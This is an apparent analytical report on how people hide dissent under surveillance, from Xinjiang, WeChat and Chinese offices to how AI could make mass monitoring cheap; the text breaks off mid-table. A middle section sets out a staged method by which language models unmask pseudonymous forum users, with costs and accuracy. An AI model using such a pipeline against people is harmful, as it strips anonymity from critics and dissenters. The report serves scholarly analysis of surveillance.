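
Much of the surveillance was careless. Businesses had to install metal detectors and apartment blocks had to lock their gates, but after a few months people walked round the detectors and left the gates open. Guards stopped looking in car boots. Tynen at first labelled moments like Munewwer's laugh as freedom or resistance. When she reread her notes, she saw at least as much fear in those moments, because people were hiding partly out of fear of going to the office to register.

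Uyghurs with enough money could also sit in a Turkish-style coffee shop with loud music and forget for an hour where they were. When Tynen listened to the other tables there in March 2017, she heard nobody mention religion or politics. People could still meet there, but, at least within her hearing, they no longer had the kind of talk Scott had in mind.

Hiding became harder that year. After officials searched every home in Tynen's apartment complex, she warned a woman nearby, whom she calls Aynur. The officials soon sealed off Aynur's complex as well. Aynur was outside at the time with her daughter, whom she had never registered there, and they spent the night in a hostel. Aynur had been keeping prayer mats and a Quran in the basement but had just thrown them out.

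### When neighbours began to report each other

Poachers in the villages Scott described could count on other villagers not to testify against them. In Xinjiang, the authorities set out to make it dangerous for people to protect each other by staying silent.

One woman explained to Tynen why she had thrown away her prayer mats, even though officials had said people could keep them. If the police found a mat, they would ask who had taught her to pray. She would be in trouble if she refused to answer, and if she answered, they would arrest her teacher. She could protect them both only by owning nothing that might lead the police to ask.

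In *Love through Fear*, Musapir describes how the authorities applied the same pressure to whole neighbourhoods. Musapir is the pen name of a Uyghur scholar who visited Xinjiang every year from 2012 to 2016 and has since relied on exiles, social media and published testimony. In 2016 a new regional Party secretary, Chen Quanguo, divided communities into small units for monitoring, with police stations every fifty to two hundred metres in the denser parts of cities. Officials assigned neighbours to spy on each other. One resident said officials could cut off a whole neighbourhood's electricity or water if people there failed to report someone suspicious. The cameras would catch the person anyway, the resident said, "so we had better report them while we can."

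This is a sensible calculation, because keeping quiet about a neighbour helps him only if the authorities can't find out some other way. People who believe that the cameras see everything will expect silence to endanger them without protecting the neighbour, even if the cameras see less than they think.

Survivors of the internment camps told the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry held in London in 2021, that interrogators had tortured them for information about other people. Detainees heard that things would go better for them and their families if they gave at least three names. Many of the resulting accusations must have been worthless, but a neighbour who feared being named had good reason to say nothing to anybody.

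Police also used a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, with a phone app for officers. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The platform combined records from checkpoints, phones and home visits. It flagged people for reasons such as using a phone registered to someone else, using an unusual amount of electricity, or leaving their registered area without permission. An officer then went to question the person and entered the answers in the app.

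Officers had to look for some behaviour that people also used to stay out of sight, such as keeping away from the neighbours or avoiding the front door. A Uyghur who kept to himself could therefore attract a visit, whereas a farmer in Kedah who did the same gave the state no information. Musapir writes that in 2017 many people buried their smartphones or threw them into rivers, while others wiped them and deleted every contact abroad. This got rid of the record, but they also lost touch with the people in it.

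Even then, some people would not do everything they were told. Musapir heard in 2016 that officials were confiscating and burning religious books. One villager said people were very afraid but unwilling to burn something sacred themselves, so they dropped the books into local rivers. In some places the books blocked the sluice gates of the irrigation canals.

### Xi Jinping on the living-room wall

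The authorities also watched people in their homes. Under a campaign called "Becoming Family", they placed more than 1.2 million people from the Han majority, many of them state employees, with Uyghur households. The visitors spent at least five days every two months with their assigned family, judging its loyalty and command of Chinese and reporting anything suspicious. According to government documents that Musapir cites, a family's behaviour in front of the visitors would affect how long its detained relatives stayed in the camps.

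Scott's offstage places had included the slave cabin and the poor man's doorstep. In Xinjiang the official could be asleep in the next room.

In 2016, almost every Uyghur home that Musapir visited in the south of the region had a picture of President Xi Jinping on the living-room wall. Videos from 2019 show a woman telling her small son to kiss "grandfather Xi" and a man singing, to a Uyghur folk tune, that Xi is our father and the Party our mother. Exiles say that neighbourhood officials asked people to put up the pictures. Musapir suspects that some of the other displays were compulsory and that others were people's own idea for keeping their families safe, but can't tell how many were of each kind.

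Musapir argues that this love for Xi comes from fear, which is by far the most likely explanation given the circumstances. By the best-known estimates, the state had detained between one and two million Uyghurs since 2017, so nearly everyone had a friend or relative in a camp. One Uyghur said the picture seemed to be looking at you and listening. The displays were a public transcript that people now had to perform at home too.

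Journalists who visited in 2019 and 2020 saw residents go through security checks mechanically even when no police were supervising. An article in the online magazine Dissident Voice recalls Scott's comparison of dominated people to the sheep he kept behind an electric fence. Sheep that have been shocked avoid the wire even when the farmer forgets to switch on the current, and from a distance they look content to stay in the field.

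The evidence mostly suggests that adults in Xinjiang did not come to believe what they were saying, though Scott thought they might. They told Musapir that things were worse than in the Cultural Revolution, and an elder complained that the officials who called Uyghurs extremists didn't realise how extreme they were themselves. But there were now very few people they could safely say this to. One of them, who evidently trusted Musapir, said, "We don't even dare to think, let alone do or say anything."

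Children may be an exception. Many of those whose parents were both in camps went to state boarding schools and orphanages, which taught them in Chinese. Uyghurs have a saying that grandparents and grandchildren now need a translator. If Scott was right about isolation, its effects would probably appear first in children who cannot follow what their grandparents say to each other, but no independent researcher can interview them.

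### A meeting place in a video game

For a few years, some Uyghurs abroad found relatives in *PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds* (PUBG), an online game in which players fight until one survives. Gazia (2026, *Resistance and Digital Communication*) interviewed five exiled Uyghur women about this between 2023 and 2025. Most had no interest in the game itself. One, called Zohre in the article, started playing at 17 only because she hoped to find her family.

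They first had to find each other without sending a message. Relatives in Xinjiang posted the names they used in the game on Chinese social media, where they knew family members abroad were looking at their profiles. The women then waited in the game's lobby when a cousin or brother might appear, and the two could talk briefly while they played.

They used code words for the most dangerous subjects. A relative "in the hospital" was in prison, and one who was "studying" was probably in a re-education camp. They also avoided ordinary religious greetings because they feared software was scanning for certain words. Some thought such phrases made the sound freeze or cut out, though a bad connection could also have caused this.

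The code hid things from family members too. In 2019 a woman called Gulnaz reached her brother and asked after their mother and another brother. He said they were studying. When Gazia interviewed her, Gulnaz still wondered whether he had meant they were in a camp. A farmer who blamed a poor crop on the weather wanted to leave the official uncertain, but Gulnaz's brother presumably wanted her to understand him and could not risk speaking more plainly.

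The game was always inside the Chinese surveillance system, since the technology company Tencent, which distributed it in China, has to cooperate with the state. Gazia suggests that it was useful because it looked trivial. She draws on the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman's argument that blocking services that millions of people use for fun causes problems for governments. The relatives relied partly on the volume of other people's chatter to hide their own, and on officials not having thought to look there.

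The women say that their relatives stopped logging in around 2021 because playing had become suspicious, and that some relatives told them to delete the game. Gazia has only the women's word for why this happened. She collected no chat logs or recordings because they could have endangered the families, so nobody can check how many people used the game or whether the police ever punished anyone for it. Relatives who had been caught could not have told her anyway. The channel lasted perhaps four years at most, and each of these women had a few short conversations through it.

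Some Uyghur families now have no contact with relatives abroad. *How China's transnational surveillance is isolating Uyghur families* (Szadziewski, 2026) describes Ablajan, a Uyghur in the United States who has not spoken to his parents since 2017, when his mother asked him not to call again. A leaked government database listed communication with relatives overseas as a reason for internment. Even in 2025, security agents questioned a man's father-in-law after the family exchanged harmless news through an intermediary.

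The authorities could isolate these people without cutting the telephone lines. They let some families make monitored or scripted calls in which everyone said things were normal, and offered others a reunion if the relative abroad would spy on fellow exiles or stop campaigning. A government spokesperson said in 2021 that communication between people in Xinjiang and their relatives abroad was "free and normal". The Uyghur Human Rights Project, which republished Szadziewski's article, campaigns against the Chinese government, and all the people he quotes live abroad. Even so, Musapir also found that contact stopped for one to three years from 2017 and resumed for some families only under tight control.

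Outside prisons, Xinjiang comes closest of these cases to Scott's limiting condition. The authorities closed most places where people could pray together or speak openly, and they broke much of the silence among neighbours that had protected evaders elsewhere. Private opinions survived, along with sayings, a few code words and some trust between close relatives. Gazia, Musapir and Szadziewski never heard from the people most thoroughly cut off, so their accounts probably overstate how much talk survived inside the region.

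### Political talk on WeChat

Elsewhere in China, most people face less physical supervision but use apps whose owners can read what they write. The most important is WeChat, which combines messaging, payments and social media. *Why the everyday is essential* (de Kloet and Poell, 2026) examines how people discussed politics on WeChat, drawing on interviews with fifteen users and four group chats with mostly Beijing-based members, each followed for six months. The fieldwork dates from 2016 to 2018, but personal circumstances and the Covid-19 pandemic delayed the writing.

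The boldest group consisted of 36 table-tennis players, most of them retired. One member wrote in 2016 that the leaders of the Communist Party claimed to serve the people but were really "eternal emperors" who drank their blood. Members of a Tsinghua University alumni group, who were mostly younger, complained about Beijing house prices but did not criticize the Party. De Kloet and Poell think age partly explains the difference, since people with careers ahead of them have more to lose.

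A political remark rarely led to a long discussion. Somebody would post a joke or change the subject, and the remark soon scrolled out of view. De Kloet and Poell call this "discursive derailment" and see it as part of a hidden transcript, though they allow that it was sometimes unintentional. That concession weakens the argument quite a lot, because group chats wander in countries without censorship too. A joke might distract a human censor skimming the chat, but it would not hide the message above it from software that checked every line.

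Other disguises were more clearly deliberate. On 4 June, the anniversary of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, many users posted a picture of a candle with an irrelevant caption. When smog covered Beijing for more than twenty days in late 2016, people could criticise the government without mentioning it by sharing a screenshot in which the actress Zhang Ziyi announced that she was taking her baby south. Almost everyone, including the censors, knew what the candle meant, so it gave users deniability more than secrecy.

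Earlier research by Gary King and colleagues, which de Kloet and Poell cite, found that the state also let much criticism of the government circulate freely, while censors systematically removed posts that might bring people together for collective action. The censors seem to have cared more about what people might do than about what people thought of them, like the chiefs in northern Mozambique who ignored mocking songs as long as the women kept working.

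The state then became less tolerant. Rules issued in September 2017 made the administrator of a group chat criminally liable for unlawful messages in it. This gave each administrator a personal reason to police the group, much as the colonial government in Njombe gave chiefs a reason to collect tax by paying them out of it. One interviewee, Gang, said that members now rarely raised political subjects, and that if someone did, another member would say the topic was "not suitable for discussion". Another interviewee said that posts which used to last half an hour now disappeared within minutes, and that the system could recognise pictures too.

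People moved sensitive talk into smaller groups with friends. This protected them from nationalists who searched for critics and published their photographs, but the company could read messages in a small group as easily as in a large one. Several interviewees knew this but thought that having fewer readers made it less likely that anyone would object. For everyday grumbling, they may have been right.

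Enough of the network survived for angry people to use it. WeChat was crucial in organising the late 2022 protests against China's Covid policies, when demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper. The sheets had no words to censor, but the people holding them in the street were protesting openly.

De Kloet and Poell could study only groups that agreed to let them watch. They posted notices in all four chats telling members that they wanted to collect material, and especially careful members could have stopped writing. One interviewee said that in a group of more than a hundred, only a handful of people talked and the rest read.

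### Slow work under a camera

Unlike most Uyghurs in Xinjiang, office workers have an employer who needs them to do work he can't easily specify. Ye and Zhao (2024), in *Knowledge Workers of the Digital World, Unite!*, interviewed thirteen educated Chinese employees about monitoring at work. A telecoms salesperson and a bank account manager worked under desk cameras, and their employers recorded the number and length of their calls. Others had to clock in through an app. Ordinary office software also let colleagues check on each other. Read receipts showed who had seen a message and not answered, and shared documents recorded who had written what.

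Ye and Zhao also analysed anonymous complaints about work on a popular account on Weibo, a Chinese social media site. They examined 306 posts from 2022 and the 2,899 comments that had received more than twenty likes. Scott would have recognised the workers' methods. Some worked slowly, and others pretended not to understand. One advised never finishing a spreadsheet too quickly, and taking a whole day over it if necessary. They aimed to perform badly enough to avoid promotion, which would bring more work, but not so badly that they lost their jobs.

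Others interfered with the monitoring itself. One used an app that faked his location so he could clock in before he arrived. Another attended online meetings from bed behind a prerecorded avatar. A woman wrote software that clicked her mouse at random while she was away, so the surveillance program recorded her as busy. The sugar workers in Mozambique had done much the same when they used stolen chalk to fake the marks their supervisors relied on as evidence of work.

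These are anonymous boasts, and Ye and Zhao selected the ones that other users liked most, so they are poor evidence of how often the tricks succeeded. Workers who lost their jobs for faking mouse clicks had less reason to recommend it. "Hidden" is also an odd description of a conversation on an account with millions of followers. Employers could read all of it, though they couldn't easily tell which of their own employees had written it.

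The two interviewees who thought of their work as a calling were less troubled by the monitoring. They also had complex jobs that timesheets measure poorly, and managers tended to judge such employees by periodic reports on their work. For employees with simpler tasks, evasion could make things worse. Remote workers' excuses for slow replies prompted their managers to monitor them more closely.

### Curtains in a phone factory

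People under observation may hide useful work as well as idleness. The management scholar Ethan Bernstein reported this in *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), a study of a very large mobile-phone factory in southern China. The managers had designed the floor so that they could see every production line. Bernstein had Chinese-born students work on the lines without telling their coworkers that they were researchers.

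The students' new colleagues soon showed them quicker ways to do the job, and how to switch back to the official method when a manager walked past. The workers were hiding better techniques they had worked out, not slacking, because explaining the techniques to a manager took time and could get them into trouble. One worker said they could produce much more if someone hung curtains round the line.

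Bernstein then tested this by putting curtains around four of the factory's production lines and comparing them with similar lines that had none. Output on the curtained lines rose by 10 to 15 percent and stayed higher over the following months. Behind the curtains, workers could try out changes, swap tasks and solve small problems without performing for anyone who passed.

This was one factory and only four lines had curtains, so the size of the gain may not hold elsewhere. The curtains may also have helped partly by cutting out distractions or making each line feel more like a team. But the students had reported seeing workers switch methods before any curtains went up, which supports Bernstein's explanation.

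The curtain surrounded the whole group, so each worker could still see and talk to everyone else on the line. Scott thought people needed this kind of contact to form a hidden transcript. Workers curtained off from one another would probably have been less productive. The managers gave up very little, because they could still count the finished phones.

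## Could machines monitor everyone?

The labourers at Sena Sugar Estates could sing about their overseer in front of him because he didn't understand the words. To punish a singer, he would have had to hear the song, get it translated, find out who had started it, decide that it mattered and send someone to deal with the culprit. Most monitoring goes through the same steps: sensing, transcription and translation, linking a record to a person, judging what matters, and acting. A ruler who fails at any of them usually can't punish the right person.

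Colonial rulers often failed at several of the steps needed to monitor people. By 2026, AI systems could cheaply do much of the translating, linking and judging of information. Sensing everyone, and acting on what the sensors picked up, was still expensive.

### The high-tech panopticon

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) worries that some future invention might let almost anyone destroy a city. A few people would use it whatever the penalty, so a state would have to catch them while they were still preparing. As an example of how it might do so, Bostrom imagines a system that monitors everyone. He calls it the high-tech panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could look into any cell without the prisoners knowing when he was looking.

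Everyone in Bostrom's example wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads what it records, and software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to an officer, who can question the wearer through the tag or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places where other sensors can record them. Encrypting messages wouldn't help, because the tag's cameras can record the screen.

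Bostrom says that if the price of monitoring fell to about $140 per person per year, a government could monitor the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. For 8.2 billion people, that would be about $1.15 trillion a year. He does not estimate the actual cost, but he thought that falling prices for cameras, storage and computing might soon make the system affordable.

The name "freedom tag" is deliberately Orwellian, and Bostrom takes no position on whether anyone should build the system. He accepts that it could help despots survive a rebellion, and that people who think everything they say is being recorded might stop saying anything provocative.

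### Sensing

An overseer in Zambezia could watch women in a cotton field from a tree, but only while he was up there. The Stasi could tap a telephone or hide a microphone in a flat, but its staff had to choose each target and install the equipment.

Billions of people now buy and carry phones with microphones. In *Smartphone-Detected Ambient Speech and Self-Reported Measures of Anxiety and Depression*, the phones of 86 people recorded 15-second clips at all hours, an average of about 3,650 per phone. Only 16 percent of the clips contained intelligible speech, and those averaged 7.4 words. Someone talking steadily for 15 seconds would say nearly forty. Ordinary pauses explain part of the difference, but phones in pockets and bags probably missed a good deal of speech too.

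Many people have no such device. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. Others can leave their phones at home, although the police in Xinjiang treated unusual phone use as grounds for a visit. Bostrom's tag avoids this problem because it is compulsory, but a government would have to make, distribute and charge billions of tags and find the people who took them off.

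### Transcription and translation

Colonial officials depended on interpreters, who might soften or omit parts of what people said. The Stasi shared a language with the people it listened to, but its typists took longer to transcribe a conversation than the conversation had lasted.

Machines can now do much of this work. Google sells a model that translates speech into speech almost immediately in more than seventy languages, for about $2.20 an hour. These are a small share of the roughly 7,000 languages people speak, but they probably include most of the largest. A ruler whose subjects mainly spoke a small language would still need people who knew it, or enough recordings to train a model.

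A correct translation may also fail to convey what the speaker meant. When Gulnaz's brother told her that their mother was studying, he might have meant that she was in a camp, which a perfect transcript would not have shown.

### Linking words to a person

The District Officer in Njombe had to write to another district to check one man's story about lost receipts. The Stasi kept huge card indexes for finding people in its files, but someone had to write and file each card.

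People who post online under invented names have relied on being too much trouble to identify. A patient investigator could often identify them from details they let slip, such as a town or a former employer, but few were worth the time. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could do the work instead.

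To avoid unmasking people who wanted to stay anonymous, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own pages on LinkedIn, where people post their careers under their real names. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. Another model, which could search the web, then tried to identify the person. It named 226 people correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

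These people were easier to find than most because they weren't hiding and had published links to their career histories. In a more realistic test, Lermen and colleagues used interviews with scientists about how they use AI, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The system named eleven, and the researchers thought nine of those names were right, but they had no list of the real names to check against.

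For larger crowds they built a system that works in stages:

1. A language model turns each person's posts into a short profile covering things like job, interests and places.
2. Software converts each profile into a list of numbers, with similar profiles getting similar numbers, so that it can quickly find the 100 closest candidates.
3. A language model compares those candidates with the person it is looking for and picks one or none.
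4. A more capable model checks the match and gives it a confidence score. An investigator who accepts only high scores gets fewer names but makes fewer mistakes.

In the main test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, the system found 45 percent of the people. An older method, adapted from research that had identified people by their Netflix film ratings, found 0.1 percent.

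Larger crowds protected people only modestly. At 90 percent accuracy, the system found 68 percent of people among 1,000 accounts and 55 percent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would still find about 27 percent among 100 million accounts, more than a thousand times as many as they tested.

People who revealed little were much harder to identify. In another test, the system tried to match two sets of posts by the same person using only comments about films. At 90 percent accuracy, it found 3 percent of those who had mentioned just one film in both sets and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. In all the tests with these accuracy figures, the person being sought was among the candidates. More of the system's answers will be wrong when many people have no second account to find.

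Lermen and colleagues think the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would notice, but at a lower price. Chinese office workers, for example, have boasted anonymously on Weibo about working slowly. Ye and Zhao analysed 2,899 popular comments, and at $4 each an employer could try to identify all the writers for less than $12,000, though many had probably written too little for this to work. The Chinese state does not need this method, because Weibo has to verify its users' identities and the police can ask it for a name.

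Software can also link faces to names. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe this as legibility in Scott's sense, because machines can now do on a huge scale what only people could do before. They also imagine an escalation in which protesters wear masks and the state gets software that can cope with masks. The protesters then switch to clothes or glasses with patterns that confuse the software, and the state starts recognising people by the way they walk. If this happens, a trick that protects people for a while leaves them under closer surveillance afterwards.

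### What it would cost to read everything

Even when a ruler has a transcript of what a named person said, someone still has to notice which sentences matter. The Stasi left about 111 kilometres of files, far more than any officer could have read. A rough calculation made for this report, not a published estimate, shows that language models can do a first reading very cheaply.

1. If 8.2 billion people each speak about 16,000 words a day, together they speak about 130 trillion words.
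2. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens, so this is about 175 trillion tokens a day.
3. At 10 cents per million tokens, reading them costs $17.5 million a day, or about $6.4 billion a year.

That is about 78 cents per person per year.

The figure of 16,000 words comes from a 2007 study of 396 college students, most of them in Austin, Texas. Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025), in *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?*, repeated the study with 2,197 people aged 10 to 94 in the United States, Switzerland, Serbia and Australia. Participants wore a recorder that captured short clips through the day, from which the researchers estimated each person's daily total. Men averaged 11,950 words and women 13,349. Using these averages lowers the estimated cost to about $5 billion a year. Individuals ranged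 from fewer than 100 words a day to more than 120,000. Nobody knows how well the averages fit the rest of the world, and they don't apply to babies, who can't talk yet.

The price of 10 cents is real but at the low end. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) lists it for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older and simple Google model, and lists a temporary price of $2 for Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon. Google charges 25 cents for the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a Chinese model at 5 cents for customers who can wait up to a day for the answer.

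| Model | Price per million tokens read | Cost of reading a year of the world's speech |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a day's wait | $0.05 | $3.2 billion |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 | $6.4 billion |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $16 billion |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $2.00 | $128 billion |

These sums all assume 16,000 words per person and cover only the reading. Providers charge more for the text a model writes, but a daily 100-token note on each person would add only about $120 million a year at Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate of 40 cents per million tokens. Languages other than English often need more tokens per word, so the actual cost would be somewhat higher.

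### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that accurate transcripts of everything already exist. The price of a token covers the model's electricity, but not the microphones, their power or the network that carries the recordings.

Having the models listen to the speech around everyone, instead of reading text, would cost about $520 billion a year, or $63 per person, which is almost half of Bostrom's $140. This assumes that people everywhere are near intelligible speech 16 percent of the time, as the phones in the 86-person study were, so each person's device would pick up nearly four hours of it a day. The estimate uses Google's price of 50 cents per million tokens of audio for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 25 tokens that its translation model counts for each second of sound. A government could pay less by using simpler speech recognition software, some of which can run on the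 phone itself.

Computing capacity may also be insufficient. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products. Processing everything people say worldwide would take about four times as many, though Google's total has probably grown a good deal since.

A model that reads one day at a time would also miss patterns over longer periods. Zuberi bin Akilimali's story looked suspicious only to someone who knew about both of his lost receipts. Rereading everyone's past year every day would multiply the cost by 365, to more than $2 trillion. A short running summary of each person would be far cheaper, but it would work only if it included the details that later mattered.

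If a model flagged one person in 1,000 worldwide each day, it would produce 8.2 million alarms. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 170,000 officers, compared with about 46 million staff at the Stasi's ratio of staff to population. But surely far more than one person in 1,000 complains about the government or the boss on any given day, so the model would have to distinguish grumbling from danger, which means inferring what people intend.

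### Can a ruler now do without crude categories?

Scott argued that states put people into crude categories because they can't handle more detailed information about so many people at once. A clerk could add up the acres in a register, for example, but had no way to use 30,000 life stories.

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models could loosen this limit. It distinguishes thin descriptions, such as test scores or crime rates, from thick ones, which explain what an act means to the people involved. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the idea of thick description famous. A thumbs-up, for example, can be approval or an insult, depending on the country. A thin description would record only the gesture, while a thick one would explain which the person meant. Until recently only people could write and interpret thick descriptions, so nobody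 could use them for a whole population.

The Njombe register illustrates what might change. When Kinyamukono Kimbawala said that the cattle in his compound belonged to his sons, an official had to decide whether to count them as his. A language model could record what he, his sons, the headman and the neighbours each said about the cattle, and point out where they disagreed. It could do this for every name in the register, and nobody would have to choose the register's columns in advance.

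Coded speech might become less safe too. Kommers and colleagues cite research in which language models distinguished ordinary uses of a phrase from its use as a "dog whistle", a phrase that sounds harmless to most people but carries a message for some. The French arsonists' threat to light a farmer's pipe worked in a similar way. They could still have denied that it was a threat, but denial helps less against a ruler who doesn't need proof.

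Kommers and colleagues hope that thick description will help hospitals, schools and social media companies serve what people really value. But they warn that a state could use it to punish Orwell's "thoughtcrime" without needing large numbers of spies. Their paper proposes the idea but does not test it, so it is weak evidence about what current models can do for a government.

They also give reasons why it might fail. A model could apply one culture's standards everywhere while appearing to have none, so the crude categories would remain but be harder to notice. They take another objection from the theorist Karen Barad, that making something legible changes it. For example, a model that watched the families in Xinjiang who hung Xi Jinping's portrait on the wall could describe in great detail behavior that they were performing because they were being watched.

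A model can use only what a person or a device has recorded. Scott used the Greek word *mētis* for practical knowledge that people gain by doing something in a particular place and often can't put into words. The workers in the phone factory taught newcomers their faster methods by demonstrating them. People who know each other well also leave much unsaid. A farmer in Kedah didn't have to tell his neighbours why there were stones in his sack. Much of this would be missing from the 130 trillion words, although cameras would catch some of it.

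How much this protects people depends on what the ruler wants. An official who wanted to run the village's farms would need the farmers' knowledge of soil and water, but one who only wanted to catch cheats could do so by opening the sack.

### What governments were already doing

There is some evidence that governments are interested in using language models to monitor people, but much of it comes from leaks and from AI companies.

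In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 text examples, part of a system that used a language model to flag sensitive material. The system's list of subjects included Taiwan and the army, but also rural poverty and police who extorted money from businesses. One example used an old saying that the monkeys scatter when the tree falls, meaning that followers desert a leader who loses power. Nobody has established who built the system, but its stated purpose was "public opinion work", a phrase Chinese officials use for censorship and propaganda.

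OpenAI reported a month earlier that it had banned ChatGPT accounts used to help promote and debug a surveillance tool. The tool's promoters said it collected social media posts about protests in Western countries and sent reports on them to the Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this. In October 2025 it reported banning a user who wanted help with a proposal to track Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. These reports don't show how well such tools work, or whether the proposed one was ever built. Governments can also start this kind of surveillance without a language model, since the police in Xinjiang had already been combining records for years with older software.

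The United States has had a public dispute about what the law should allow. Defence and intelligence agencies were using Anthropic's Claude models when the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, insisted that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive refused to allow the models to be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

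The US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, and in the past nobody had the time to put them all together. Amodei says that powerful AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". He thinks this is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. He objects only to domestic surveillance and supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

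Before Amodei published his statement, Emil Michael, a senior official at the department, had argued that mass domestic surveillance was already illegal, so the department would never do it, according to the news site Zeale. He and Amodei may have meant different things by the term, since an official might not count buying records that are on sale as surveillance. Neither claimed that the department was already using Claude this way. The talks failed, and President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. One company's refusal can't prevent this kind of surveillance by itself, because a government can use another supplier or run an open model on its own computers.

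### Acting on it

A government that knows exactly who has broken a rule still has to enforce it. French officials in West Africa had lists of the men who had missed the draft but caught very few of them.

Acting takes little effort when the government controls something a person needs and can withhold it by computer. It can freeze a bank account, block a phone or refuse to sell someone a train ticket. If the men of Njombe had received their wages through accounts that the government could debit, it could have taken the 8 shillings in tax without collectors, with very little surveillance, and without knowing whether anyone had gone to Mbeya.

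Physical work is different, because no computer could have made a woman in Mozambique weed her cotton properly. Someone would still have had to go to the field. If only one person in 10,000 needed a visit each day, the world's police would have to make 820,000 visits a day. Bostrom expects few people to ignore repeated warnings, which is plausible as long as they believe somebody will come.

In 2026 people still make most arrests, and they can refuse an order or take a bribe. In Bostrom's example, software and other people also watch the officers. If the headmen of Njombe had worn cameras round their necks, they could not easily have taken bribes from taxpayers.

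## Could machines predict who will resist?

People who resist by working slowly or feigning ignorance hide only their intent. A recording of a woman weeding slowly all morning in a Mozambican cotton field would have looked much the same whether she was ill, worn out from growing her family's food, or deliberately holding back her labour. A ruler who records everything still has to work out why people acted as they did and what they will do next.

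Rulers can also ignore intent and punish people for the result, as the government of Niassa did with its cotton quota. But this punishes the sick along with the unwilling, and people who can easily meet the quota have no reason to grow more. A ruler who could tell unwilling workers from exhausted ones could get more out of both, and one who could predict evasion might prevent it.

Researchers have tested how well machines predict people, mostly on volunteers who had little to hide. The results probably overstate how well the same methods would work on people trying to deceive a ruler.

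### Predicting how a life will go

The best-known older test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since their children were born. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how 160 teams of researchers received data from birth to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld. In 2020 they reported that even the best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple model that used a few facts.

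One outcome was whether the family had been evicted. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 6 percent of families in the teams' training data had been. Predicting that no family would be evicted would therefore be right about 94 percent of the time but miss every eviction. Accuracy figures for rare events mean little without a comparison like this.

The findings had changed little by October 2026. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) used machine learning and detailed data about people over many years to predict hundreds of outcomes, and again found little improvement over a simple procedure.

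Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families households to find out why prediction was so hard. They combined the interviews with a standard method for separating the prediction error caused by having too few examples from the error that would remain even with unlimited examples. Some error would remain because two families that look identical in the data can still turn out differently. They concluded that we should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

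But the second kind of error depends on what the survey recorded. Surveyors who visit a family every few years will miss the uncle who quietly pays the rent. An overseer that watched all the time would see him, and some of what looks like luck in a survey would then have a visible cause. But even an overseer that constantly watched a nine-year-old could not record an accident she would have at twelve.

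People's own writing may also be more informative than their survey answers. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, published in 2025, used language models to predict cognitive ability and education from essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The predictions were about as accurate as those from genetic data or expert assessments, or more accurate. However, cognitive ability and education are broad, stable traits, unlike a decision to put stones in a tax collector's sack.

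### Digital twins

A "digital twin" is a language model given information about one person and asked to answer questions as that person would. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. The twins reached a "relative accuracy" of 85 percent on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If people repeat their own answers 80 percent of the time, a twin with a relative accuracy of 85 percent gets 68 percent of the answers right.

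A digital twin can match a person's answers well without knowing much about that person. Most people prefer holidays to paying tax, so a twin that gave that answer would match almost anybody. But a ruler who wants to know which of two neighbours is hiding grain has to predict how people differ on the same question.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their 1,784 participants had earlier answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and politics, which took nearly two and a half hours on average. The researchers gave each participant's digital twin all of that person's answers. They then ran 19 new studies in which people and twins answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a certain job.

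The researchers scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale of 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. To see how much the personal data helped, they also tested models with less of it.

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
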